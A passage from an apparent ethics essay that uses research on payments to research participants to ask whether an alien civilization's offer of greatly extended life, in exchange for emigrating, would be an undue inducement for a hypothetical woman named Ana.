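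This reasoning is hard to apply to Ana. A review committee can assess a trial separately from the fee, but the new life is both what Ana would be agreeing to and what tempts her to agree. There is also no committee that both societies trust to judge whether moving is reasonable.

A large offer might still cloud her judgement. Ambuehl (2024), in *An experimental test of whether financial incentives constitute undue inducement in decision-making*, offered American students either $3 or $30 to eat insects. When students could choose a video to help them decide, the larger offer raised the share who picked the one in favour of eating insects from 81% to 89%. They later had to look at, touch and smell the insects, then name the lowest payment they would accept. By that measure, around a fifth of choices at $3 had left the student worse off, compared with just under a tenth at $30. In a second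 experiment, participants could accept €20 to €80 to risk losing €100. Neither experiment supported allowing small payments while banning large ones.

Ambuehl also showed that a perfectly rational person would look for more encouragement as the offer grew, because wrongly refusing $30 costs more than wrongly refusing $3. So if Ana would rather hear from happy emigrants than from unhappy ones, we cannot conclude that she has lost her judgement. But Ambuehl could compare each student's decision with the price that student named after handling the insects, and handling them was unlikely to change anyone's idea of a good life. If Ana moves, the price she would name afterwards may reflect values she acquired by moving.

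Al, Brehaut and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical permissibility of financial incentives*, argue that a payment can be wrong even if it leads nobody into danger or confusion. They imagine someone who distrusts the researchers and doesn't want to take part, but cannot bring herself to refuse the money. They think the payment then controls her. They use Christman's idea of feeling alienated from one's own decision to identify such cases, with regret and dropout rates as indirect measures. They suggest a limit of 100 euros until there is better evidence. A field worker in Kenya, quoted in *What Are Fair Study Benefits in International Health Research?*, says of excessive benefits that "you don't have to decide, the price is too good to reject".

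A neighbour of Ana's who believes that humans should govern themselves might accept the two hundred years and despise herself for it. If the civilization knew this about her and made the offer anyway, she would have a fair complaint. Ana, however, valued a successful departure above staying even before contact, so if the offer makes success likely enough, she can accept it for reasons she already had. Both women may find the offer irresistible, but only the neighbour would have to act against her convictions to accept it, so its size alone can't make it wrong. Regret rates would not help much in distinguishing such cases, since emigrants whose values have changed may no longer regret their choice.

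Millum and Garnett accept that offers leave consent valid, but they think some offers subject a person to someone else's will. This happens when three conditions hold: she accepts because she finds every alternative unacceptable, the other party has helped to make acceptance her only acceptable option, and that party has purposes she does not share. Their example is a company that offers people living on less than a dollar a day $100 to join a drug trial. Participants may be better off overall and still lose some freedom. A purely charitable gift does not reduce the recipient's freedom in this way, because the giver and the recipient both want the recipient to be better off.

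Largent and colleagues reply that researchers who did not take away people's other options have not made taking part the only acceptable one. The civilization may not be able to give Ana quite the same reply, because she did not find growing old unacceptable until she saw people who don't age. If she now does, she may feel she has to accept an offer she could once have declined, and the offer comes from the people whose lives unsettled her. If they want emigrants for their own purposes, they stand to gain from a dissatisfaction they helped to cause, even if they never meant to.

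They could avoid much of this by offering the treatment without requiring anyone to move. A clinic at the border could stop ageing in anyone who asked, and patients could then go home. The humans would need to ask for the clinic first, though, because opening it uninvited would be hard to reconcile with a promise to leave them alone.
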